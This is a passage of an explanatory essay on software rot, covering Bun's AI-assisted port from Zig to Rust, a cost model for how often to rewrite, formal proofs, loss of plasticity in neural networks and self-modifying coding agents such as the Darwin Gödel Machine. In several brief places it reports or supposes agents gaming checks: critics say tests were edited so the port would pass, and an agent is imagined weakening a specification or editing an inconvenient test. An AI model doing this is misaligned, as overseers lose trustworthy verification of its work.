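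The stable release took much longer than the port, arriving on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. Shortly before the release, Piirainen, a long-time user, complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Sumner had announced and missed a series of dates. He also said that the gap between stable releases was the longest since 2022 and that the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. The team had kept adding features, so the port didn't cause all of the delay. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announces new tools for images and browser automation, rewritten networking modules, and fixes for over 2,900 issues since version 1.3.

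Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list fixes for another 202 issues. At least 15 of the individual faults in the notes are regressions introduced in version 1.4.0. In one, Bun gave up too early on web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less. The notes don't show whether the port or the new features caused these regressions. On 10 October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported 166 more fixes. Many of the fixes in these releases concern old faults or differences from Node.js, a rival program, so the totals don't measure the port's mistakes. Comparing the number of regressions in each release before and after the port, adjusted for the amount of new code, would be more informative.

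In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be enough to check a million lines that people hadn't reviewed. Part of the answer is that Rust's compiler catches many memory errors even when no test covers them. But it wouldn't catch a storage limit of 64 that should have been 2,048, and the tests missed that too. Kelley is right that passing the old tests is weak evidence that the new code is free of such mistakes.

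The tests may have changed too. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' claims that someone altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any, which doesn't rule out editing them. Some edits would have been reasonable. One test expected Bun to reject a file with 25,000 levels of nesting because the Zig version ran out of memory for it. The Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. If agents can edit the tests, someone has to check that each edit has a reason like this.

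Kelley also argues that Bun's developers needed to spend more time fixing bugs, not switch languages, and that they could have made several of the advertised improvements in Zig. The port did come with large gains. After 2,000 runs of one task, the last Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version 609. But Bun's developers didn't spend $165,000 on having Claude repair the Zig code, so we can't tell whether replacing it did more good than repairing it would have.

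### Translating a design and replacing it

Sumner kept Bun's architecture. He wanted the Rust code to look as if a machine had converted it line by line, so that anyone who knew the old code could understand the new. This also made the work easier to check, because a reviewer could compare each Rust file with the Zig file it came from.

In a forum thread about Kelley's essay, also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one participant argues that the price of the port is therefore misleading. A traditional rewrite would have produced code in the normal style of Rust, whereas Bun's developers still have to convert theirs. About 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to guarantee some things that Rust's compiler would normally check. Piirainen takes this as a sign that the port didn't deliver the safety that justified it. Sumner replies in effect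 that most of these sections are a single line, often a call to a library in another language, and that their number should fall as the team refactors.

The port did improve the structure in one way. The Zig code was a single unit, in which any part could depend on any other. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster, and Rust doesn't allow packages to depend on each other in a circle. The agents had to find these circles, which Sumner calls the trickiest class of error, and move code to break them. Breaking circles can greatly reduce propagation cost, so the improvement could be substantial, but he gives no measurements.

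Nearly every line of Bun relied on the choice of Zig, which makes that choice architecture in Hanson's sense. He would expect it to have become very hard to change. It had become so for people, but agents changed it in eleven days because most of the edits followed rules that Sumner and Claude could write down in advance. Changing how the parts of a program work together is a separate task, which translation leaves undone. If agents translated the bicycle-hire program into Rust, each hire would still have exactly one due-back time, and the check for the letter H would still be in two places.

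Google has used AI to make a more limited kind of change in many places. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes replacing 32-bit identification numbers, which could run out, with 64-bit ones. Three developers carried out 39 such migrations over twelve months, making 93,574 edits in 595 submitted changes. A language model wrote about 69% of the edits. The developers used tools to find the places that needed changing, ran automatic tests on the results, and sent them to other engineers for review. They estimated that the work took half as long as it would have by hand, a much smaller gain than Bun's. People still had to spend time finding, checking and approving the edits.

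Governments want to move a lot of old software to other languages. In 2024, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called TRACTOR to translate C code into Rust automatically. C is an older language with the same memory problems as Zig. DARPA wants the translated code to match what a skilled Rust programmer would write. That is a harder goal than Bun's, because a program reorganised to suit Rust no longer matches the original file by file.

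A new architecture would be even harder to check. Tests of what users see would still be useful, but reviewers would lose the tests of the old internal parts and couldn't compare each new file with an old one. Someone would also have to decide which future changes the design should make easy, and they couldn't work that out from the old program.

### How often to rewrite

Cheaper rewrites let an owner rewrite more often, but by less than one might expect. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a rewrite costs R and removes all the rot. Afterwards, the yearly cost of rot rises steadily by g each year. If the owner rewrites every T years, the average yearly cost is

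R/T + gT/2

The first part is the cost of the rewrite, spread over T years. The second is the average cost of rot, which starts at zero and reaches gT just before the next rewrite. Waiting longer reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when

T = √(2R/g)

and the average yearly cost is then √(2Rg). The table measures all costs in person-years of work.

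| Situation | R | g | Best interval | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 50 | 1 | 10 years | 10 |
| AI makes rewrites 100 times cheaper | 0.5 | 1 | 1 year | 1 |
| AI makes rewrites and the extra work from rot 100 times cheaper | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10 years | 0.1 |
| AI makes rewrites 100 times cheaper, but the cost of rot rises ten times as fast | 0.5 | 10 | About 4 months | 3.2 |

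If AI cuts the cost of rewrites and the cost of the extra work from rot by the same factor, the owner saves a lot of money but keeps each version for just as long. More frequent rewriting makes sense only if AI cuts the cost of replacing programs by more than it cuts the cost of working on messy ones. Bun suggests this could be true for translation, since the agents had a complete old program to copy and thorough tests to check the copy against.

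The Bun port also allows a rough estimate of the saving. Assuming an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the tokens cost about as much as two-thirds of a person-year, compared with Sumner's estimate of three person-years by hand. That makes the port about 4.5 times cheaper, which would roughly halve the best interval between rewrites. The gain in speed was far greater, since the port took eleven days instead of a year. This may matter more in practice, because the old system changes little in eleven days and the new one has little to catch up on.

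The model overstates the benefit of translation, because a translated program keeps most of its old structure. If each rewrite removes only half the accumulated rot, the cost of rot rises from gT to 2gT between rewrites, and averages 1.5gT instead of 0.5gT. The lowest average total cost is then about 73% higher, whatever R and g are, and the owner has to rewrite more often to reach it. A rewrite that removes no rot is never worth paying for.

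The risk of failure also lengthens the best interval between rewrites. If half of all attempts fail, a successful rewrite takes an average of 100 person-years instead of 50, counting the failed attempts, and the best interval grows from 10 years to about 14. Owners who put up with old systems may be sensibly allowing for this risk. An AI that needed just as much work per attempt but failed less often would still make it worthwhile to replace systems sooner.

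### Proofs that a change is safe

Tests check a program only on particular cases, and even Bun's 1.4 million checks missed serious faults. A mathematical proof can cover every case. The programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and proves that the code always meets it. A program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. If AI could write such proofs, it could repair or restructure code without people having to read each change, because the checker would reject any faulty proof.

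The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel for devices that need high security. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C match a specification of about 4,900 lines. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. The kernel took about two person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, although nearly half of that went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team found 144 bugs in the C code while proving it correct, after finding 16 by testing.

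A proof has to change with the program, and Klein and colleagues recorded how much work this took. They added a function that combined several existing operations, which took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. They also introduced a new kind of temporary permission that let one program reply to another efficiently. This affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions that the proof relied on in many other places. Updating the proof took about a person-year, and some of that work was in parts of the kernel unrelated to the new feature.

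The effort involved follows the pattern Hanson describes. Additions that fit the design were easy to prove correct, while a small change to a basic assumption took a great deal of work. A proof makes such assumptions explicit, so nobody can break one without noticing, but it also adds more material that depends on them. Unless proofs become easier to update, they could make a program safer but harder to change.

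AI has started to reduce the work of writing proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether language models could take thousands of specifications and write code for each, with a proof that it was correct. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. The success rate was 44% in Verus, which works with Rust, and 27% in Lean, which usually requires more of the argument to be written out. Most of the tasks were short, and the models are now more than a year old.

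*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes a larger example. His colleague Kim Morrison used Claude, a general-purpose model, to rebuild the widely used compression program zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Claude needed little human guidance. But it wrote the code and the proof together, for a problem with an unusually clear specification. Keeping an existing proof valid through years of changing demands is a separate skill, and it matters more for rot. If AI could have done seL4's person-year of proof repair in a day, much of the objection to proofs would disappear.

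Kiran Gopinathan tested the new compression program in *Lean Proved This Program Was Correct; Then I Found a Bug* (2026). He found no memory errors in the code that Claude had proved correct, but he found one in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was correct. He also found a way to crash the part of the program that reads archive files, which nobody had tried to prove correct. The 2009 seL4 proof also relied on assumptions, namely that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code worked properly.

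A specification can also be wrong. The bicycle-hire shop could specify that nobody whose booking number begins with H pays a late fee, and an AI could prove that the program obeys this rule, but members of the cycling club would still have to pay. The proof also wouldn't show how many places a programmer has to edit to change the rule, unless the specification covered that. And an agent that found a proof difficult might weaken the specification instead, much as it might edit an inconvenient test. People would therefore still have to read the specification, which for seL4 was more than half as long as the C code.

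Translation avoids some of this, because the old program can serve as the specification. An AI would have to prove that the new version gives the same result as the old one for every input. It wouldn't need to know why the letter H matters, so it could preserve undocumented rules that Spolsky feared a new team would lose. Such a proof would have exposed the missing file and the storage limit of 64 in Bun. But it would also have required the Rust version to reproduce the old memory errors, unless someone had identified them as mistakes.

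## Whether neural networks lose the ability to learn

Agents could port Bun in eleven days because its code and tests recorded what it did. A neural network's only record of what it has learned is its weights, and few groups of weights form a module that a developer could find, understand and change separately. Because developers change the weights by training rather than by editing, teaching the network one thing can alter all of it, and measures such as the number of files changed have no obvious equivalent.

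Networks are easier to study than old programs in one respect, because researchers can copy a network exactly, train the copy on a new task to see how well it learns, and then delete it. They can also train a fresh network on the same task to estimate how hard it should be to learn.

A network that keeps training can deteriorate in two ways. Suppose it learns to recognise birds and then cars. If it now makes many mistakes with birds, it has forgotten. If it learns cars less well than a fresh network would, it has lost plasticity, which is closer to software rot. Forgetting, which is more like a software regression, can be so sharp that researchers call it catastrophic. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a persistent problem when developers train a language model on one task after another. It can also happen within a single subject. According to *The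 Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a common way of training language models to reason can reduce the number of problems they can solve, because practice on some problems interferes with others.

### Resuming from old weights

A company that receives new data every day would like to continue training from yesterday's weights instead of starting again. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested whether this works as well as starting again. They randomly split a collection of labelled images in half. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, and then on the whole collection. They trained another on the whole collection, starting from random weights. The table gives the percentage of previously unseen images that each network labelled correctly, first for the fresh start and then for the resumed training.

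| Images | 18-layer network | Three-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 78.0, 74.4 | 39.4, 36.1 | 33.8, 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 41.4, 35.0 | 11.6, 9.9 | 10.2, 9.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6, 93.5 | 76.7, 69.4 | 22.4, 22.2 |

Resuming training hardly affected logistic regression, a much simpler method with no layers of learned features. The layered networks usually did worse when they resumed, even though both halves of the data came from the same collection and the task never changed. Even a few passes through the first half did some damage. When Ash and Adams supplied new images in batches of 1,000 and resumed training after each batch, the gap widened as the batches accumulated.

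The resumed networks learned the training images as well as the fresh networks did, but what they learned applied less well to new images. This is a narrower failure than an inability to learn. Ash and Adams also left out some techniques that developers normally use, such as lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) as training proceeds.

The researchers tried many combinations of settings to close the gap. Some resumed networks did match the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights bore so little relation to their starting weights that training had in effect replaced the old network.

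### Thousands of tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used much longer sequences of tasks. Each task was to tell apart a random pair from 1,000 categories of photograph, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. Because the pairs were random, later tasks were no harder on average than early ones.

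The networks correctly classified up to 88% of test images on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, a simple kind with no hidden layers. The learning rate affected when the decline began, and with some settings performance rose at first. But Dohare and colleagues found the decline across a wide range of networks and training methods.

They also trained a network to distinguish five categories from CIFAR-100, then ten, and so on up to all 100. It kept training on the old categories, so forgetting them couldn't explain a drop in accuracy. More categories make the task harder, so at each stage the researchers compared the network with a fresh one trained on the same categories. The older network was ahead at first because its earlier training helped. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

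Another experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk while the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. A standard algorithm did well until the first change, then got worse after each one. The researchers also ran it for 50 million steps with constant friction. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the robot failed at every attempt. In reinforcement learning, a system meets new situations as it improves, so its data can change even when the task doesn't.

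Many of the networks' units had become dormant. A unit is a small calculating element that combines numbers from the previous layer and passes a result to the next, and a dormant one passes on almost nothing. Dohare and colleagues' main remedy, continual backpropagation, finds little-used units and resets them. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

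From time to time, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the reset unit has no effect on the network's answers until further training changes those weights. New units start with a score of zero, so the algorithm exempts them from resetting for a while. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it reset only about one of the 512 units in the last layer for every 200 updates.

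This method removed the loss of plasticity in the CIFAR-100 experiment and kept performance high over 5,000 of the paired tasks. The robot kept improving for all 50 million steps when the method was combined with a small penalty on large weights. Dohare and colleagues say that the networks keep their plasticity "apparently indefinitely", which no finite experiment can show. But the result is strong evidence that networks don't have to lose plasticity just because they keep learning.

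### Language models that train for longer

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller set of examples, for instance to learn to follow instructions. More pretraining makes a better base model, so we would expect it to make a better fine-tuned model too.

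*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. The researchers took copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. It performed at the level of a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers didn't find this effect in models with seven billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

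The saved copies also differed in their learning rates, because OLMo's developers had lowered the rate during pretraining. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models from scratch and lowered the rate to zero in every case. They added random noise to the finished weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

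Their mathematical model suggests why. In a simple network that learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, learning a pattern of strength s removes s² from the error. It also gives the noise something new to disturb, which adds cs, where c depends on the amount of noise. The change in error after the noise is therefore

cs − s²

If c is 1, learning a pattern of strength 3 reduces the error by 6, but learning one of strength 0.5 increases it by 0.25. Late in training, only weak patterns are left to learn, and learning them still improves the network as long as nobody disturbs it.

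The damage includes forgetting as well as poorer learning. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, the versions with longer pretraining did no worse on the new task but forgot more of what they had learned earlier. A lower learning rate limits the forgetting, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

The harm from long pretraining also depends on how developers fine-tune. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared an abrupt switch to fine-tuning with a gradual one, and with replay, which keeps mixing in some pretraining data. Both alternatives reduced the harm. Some of a network's apparent loss of the ability to learn may therefore come from the sudden change of data.

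### Whether larger models escape

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge looked for loss of plasticity in models with the same general design as today's language models (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026). They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents tokens. Each model read 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then began the cycle again with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, and the main training never included Vietnamese, so the language was new to the model every time.

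At first, extra cycles helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese, because some of what they had learned from other languages carried over. Later cycles made them worse at it. The decline began straight after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in one with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted a formula to these turning points:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with seven billion it gives about 9 trillion. Both figures fit what Springer and colleagues saw in OLMo. But models of these sizes are much larger than the ones Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, and even some of those were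 some way off the curve.

Developers do train models for this long. Springer and colleagues mention that Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula would put the start of its decline at about 10 trillion. But a model at that point has only stopped improving at learning Vietnamese. At its best, the largest model's total errors during the Vietnamese training were over 1.5% lower than after its first cycle, so it would have had to decline for some time to return to where it began. The effects in this study are small, and it compares the model with itself earlier in training instead of with a fresh one.

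The three smallest models also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task can't be the whole cause. This is perhaps the study's most important result, because ordinary pretraining is more like that mixture than like a series of separate languages.

Nobody has found the cause of this loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the 12-million-weight model, plasticity kept falling after the share of dormant units stopped rising. The average size of the weights and the behaviour of the attention heads, which relate one token to others, didn't explain the loss any better. *AltNet* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, also says the precise cause is unknown.

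Forgetting remains a problem in larger models. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests a method that lets a language model with about 1.4 billion weights learn without altering the file its developers distribute. After four updates, the model kept only 31% of its recall of the first task. Each update had about 82.5% as much room for learning as the one before. Because 0.825¹² is about 0.10, twelve updates would use up about 90% of the model's total capacity to learn this way. The limits that protect the file cause some of this loss, and the paper has no comparison without them, so the figures may be a poor guide to ordinary training.

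### OpenAI Five and its replacement

These experiments use tasks that researchers designed for the purpose. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is a rare example of one network that a team kept for months while changing almost everything around it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned by playing against itself from June 2018 and defeated the world champions in April 2019. During those ten months, the game's publisher released new versions, and the team made more than twenty major changes, including giving the network new information, new actions and more units.

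Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the team developed a method it called surgery. To add a new input, such as the time until a certain creature appears, it connected the input to the network with weights set to zero. The network then played exactly as before, and training could adjust the new weights if the input proved useful. When the team doubled the size of the network's main layer, it couldn't preserve the old behaviour exactly, so it used random weights small enough not to harm the play. It introduced new actions in a growing share of the practice games.

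Surgery could add parts but seldom remove them. The network still received obsolete information, which the team set to constant values. It also kept 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment, which seemed harmless because they didn't affect what the network could learn. A team member later found by accident that setting them to zero made the network win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version.

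After the championship, the team trained a new network, called Rerun, on the final version of everything. The computing figures below are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion calculations per second. The figures count only the computing used to update the weights.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 180 days of training over ten months | About two months |
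| Computing | 770 by the championship | 150 |
| Game and inputs | Changed about every two weeks | Final version throughout |
| Number of weights | 43 million for the first eight weeks, then about 157 million | Final size throughout |
| Training settings | Many experiments during the run | A simpler schedule based on what the team had learned |
| Strength | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

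Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it, while OpenAI Five had levelled off. Berner and colleagues conclude that surgery saved a lot of time but left the network weaker than one trained from scratch could become.

This result doesn't establish loss of plasticity, because too much else differed between the runs. Rerun had no habits from an older game to unlearn, and it was trained without the team's failed experiments with the settings, such as frantic changes to the learning rate in the days before one tournament in search of a quick improvement. OpenAI Five also finished with a learning rate one-fifth of the lowest that Rerun used, which may have slowed its improvement. There was only one run of each kind. To isolate the effect of old weights, the team could have trained OpenAI Five on the final game with Rerun's full schedule and checked whether it caught up.

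Starting over with a new network also had a drawback. OpenAI Five had learned to use the item Divine Rapier late in its training without trouble. A new network that had the item from the beginning could get steadily worse, but it kept improving if the team banned the item. The team suspected that the new network encountered the item too early in training, and that the old network had benefited from learning other things first.

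Despite Rerun's success, it made sense for the team to keep the old network while the design was changing every two weeks and to replace it only once the design had settled. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty fresh starts would have stretched the project from ten months to forty. Rerun took about a fifth of the original's computing, but only because the first run had shown the team what to build.

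### Keeping a network able to learn

Most of the remedies that researchers have tried fit the division into prevention, repair and replacement, though a few sit between two of these.

| Remedy | What it does | Class | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | Pulls every weight towards zero at each step | Prevention | Can weaken what the network learns |
| Replay or a gradual switch | Mixes old data with new | Prevention, mainly of forgetting | Needs the old data |
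| Added capacity | Gives the network more weights | Prevention for a time | A larger network needs more computing and may still decline |
| Continual backpropagation | Resets a few little-used units | Repair, done continuously | Dohare and colleagues tested it only on fairly small networks |
| Shrink and perturb | Shrinks all the weights and adds noise | Repair, or partial replacement | More shrinking means more retraining |
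| Training from scratch | Discards the old weights | Replacement | Repeats the whole cost of training |

A penalty on large weights is a form of regularisation, meaning any restraint on how a network fits its data. It was enough to keep plasticity high in Dohare and colleagues' paired tasks. With the walking robot, it kept the weights so small that the system failed to settle into a good way of walking. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that language models trained with a penalty of a common strength still lost plasticity. They cite *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) as evidence that a stronger penalty helps, though it makes the base model somewhat worse.

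Ash and Adams proposed shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, it changes every weight by the rule

new weight = λ × old weight + a small random number

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 1 and no noise, this is ordinary resumed training, and with λ at 0 it is a fresh start. Moderate shrinking hardly affects the answers of many networks, because all the signals inside them shrink together. In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy tended to improve with more shrinking, but training took longer. Developers can therefore choose how much of the old network to give up.

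Resetting a network completely can be a mistake. *FIRE* (2026) tested resets on language models that had trained for too long on one body of text and then had to learn from another. A completely reset model couldn't outperform the old one, even though the old one had lost plasticity, presumably because the old one retained a lot of useful knowledge. A partial reset worked better. Ash and Adams got different results, but their fresh networks could train again on all the old images along with the new ones.

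Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and put new information in its instructions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that such methods adapt quickly to each new stage but do worse on later tasks. Distillation, in which a model trains to imitate another model's outputs, built up knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards. Agents that keep their weights fixed and edit their own code or memory avoid loss of plasticity, but that code and memory can rot.

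### How far the comparison with software holds

Loss of plasticity resembles software rot in the respect most central to its definition: earlier changes make later ones harder. The comparison with fresh networks rules out the possibility that the later tasks were simply harder. Springer and colleagues also found that a change of a given size does more unintended damage in a model that has trained for longer, much as a repair may cause more new faults in a program whose parts have become entangled. Both problems arise without physical wear, which gives some support to Hanson's comparison of old software with ageing brains.

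The mechanisms look different, however. A tangled program has too many links between its parts, while a network with dormant units has parts that have stopped contributing. Networks can also lose plasticity without any new kind of demand, as happened in the mixed-language experiment. Parnas's "ignorant surgery" has no counterpart in ordinary training, because a network can be damaged without anyone misunderstanding it. OpenAI Five resembles old software more than the other cases do because it had obsolete inputs and leftover numbers, but these came from its engineers' alterations, not from training.

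Networks and programs differ even more in how they can be repaired. Continual backpropagation can reset a unit without identifying what it did, because a low score indicates that little depends on the unit, and training will soon correct any harm. This makes network repair easy to automate. A programmer who deleted little-used code on the same principle would remove checks that matter only once a year, so success with networks is weak evidence that AI could repair programs as easily.

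Replacement is simpler for networks too, as long as the owner has kept the training data or can produce it again. OpenAI Five's data came from games against itself, so Rerun could generate all it needed. Nobody had to work out why the old network played as it did. An AI system that had learned for years from events nobody recorded would be much harder to replace, because its weights might be the only record of what it had learned.

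Developers' habit of retraining from scratch is only limited evidence that networks lose the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the usual way to add a lot of new data was to discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together, even though this could cost millions of dollars for a large language model. We would expect this if trained networks had trouble learning new things. But a developer who trains a new base model usually also wants a larger network, a better design or cleaner data, and would have reason to start again even if the old network could still learn perfectly well. Developers would also start again if they feared that further training would make the old network forget what it had learned.

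Developers often fine-tune a base model separately for each purpose, always starting from the same saved weights. A hundred products built this way show that the model can take one round of further training, but not that it could take a hundred rounds in succession, as a system that never stopped learning would have to. A developer could test this by training an old base model and a fresh network of the same design on the same new data, with the old data available to both, and repeating this for every new batch over several years.

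## Systems that rewrite their own code

According to *The View from Nowhere* (2026), coding agents that improve themselves by evolution keep the underlying language model fixed and edit the software around it, including the agent's tools, instructions and order of steps. An agent also uses this software to make its next change, so a bad edit can leave it worse at making repairs.

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Goedel Machines* describes a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help it achieve its goal. Such proofs are impractical for today's agents, because whether a change helps can depend on how the agent's model was trained. A tool for running tests, for example, might help one agent and confuse another. Recent systems therefore make the change first and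 test the result.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had a tool for running commands and an editing tool that could only show or replace whole files.

In each round, the system picks an agent as a parent. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's program and the record of a task the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement. The parent makes that change to a copy of its code, called the child. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks and discards it if it can no longer edit code. Otherwise the child joins an archive and attempts 50 more tasks, and the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. The archive keeps every working agent, including those that score worse than their parents, and any of them may become a parent later.

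The system favours agents that score well and have few working children. It chooses each one with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 when it has no children and 0.1 after it has four working children. An agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the system will still pick it about half as often as the better agent after that agent has had four working children.

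A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the original agent and 51% for the best open-source agent designed by people. In another run, on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the success rate on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes let agents view particular lines and replace particular pieces of text. Another made an agent check whether it had edited anything besides test files, and try again if it hadn't.

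Some of these improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini was only about one percentage point better than the original when it ran on either of two Claude models. Hanson would expect a system to become fitted to its circumstances in this way. However, the Claude models did much better than o3-mini with the original agent, so they may have needed the changes less.

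### What happened without the archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the system. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the best agent solved in the smaller task sets from the main runs.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
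| Keeps the archive, but the original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version without an archive made almost no progress. It replaced the old agent with each new one that could still edit code, even if the new one scored lower. Zhang and colleagues explain that a poor change then made later improvements harder. This is close to the definition of rot, but the changes could have had this effect without tangling the code. An agent that has damaged its editing tool will do all its later work badly, even if the rest of its program is well organised.

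Building on the best agent so far nearly doubled the SWE-bench score. Programmers can do much the same by undoing changes that turn out badly, so the result without an archive is a poor guide to how well a sensible maintainer would do. The archive added about ten more percentage points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. These gains are probably real, since the full system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, although the paper gives only one result for each restricted version.

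Old copies also protected the system from fatal mistakes. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the agents could still edit code. If every change carried that risk and the system had kept no copies, its chance of surviving ten changes would have been

0.513¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Only 32.5% of agents could still edit code in the version without an archive and in the one where the original agent made every change. This figure covers whole runs, so it doesn't show whether changes to later generations failed more often than the same kinds of change to early ones. That comparison would make rot easier to detect.

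### A good agent can be a poor ancestor

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher score will also be better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, a self-improving coding agent that promotes its best-scoring version to make the next change (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026), the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27. Squaring these figures suggests that an agent's score explained only 7% to 19% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

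Selecting self-modifying agents by score can encourage rot, because a program can score well and still be hard to change. Suppose one agent gains three points by adding special cases to its main function, making it so complicated that most later changes break it. Another loses two points by splitting that function into modules, and its descendants improve steadily. A system that selects by score will tend to build on the first agent rather than the second. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

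The weak correlations could have causes other than tangled code. An agent that solves half of all tasks on average could easily solve anywhere from 44% to 56% of a sample of 60, and such noise weakens any correlation. Some agents also had more descendants than others, which gave them more chances to produce a high scorer. One branch may have done better because the model happened to propose a better idea there. To isolate the effect of rot, researchers could choose agents with equal scores but different histories, and have the same outside agent make the same changes to all of them.

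Wang and colleagues' own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. The clade's score is

tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 26 of 40. A's own score is higher, but its clade (A and its descendants) scores 28% and B's scores 60%, so the system will usually build on B.

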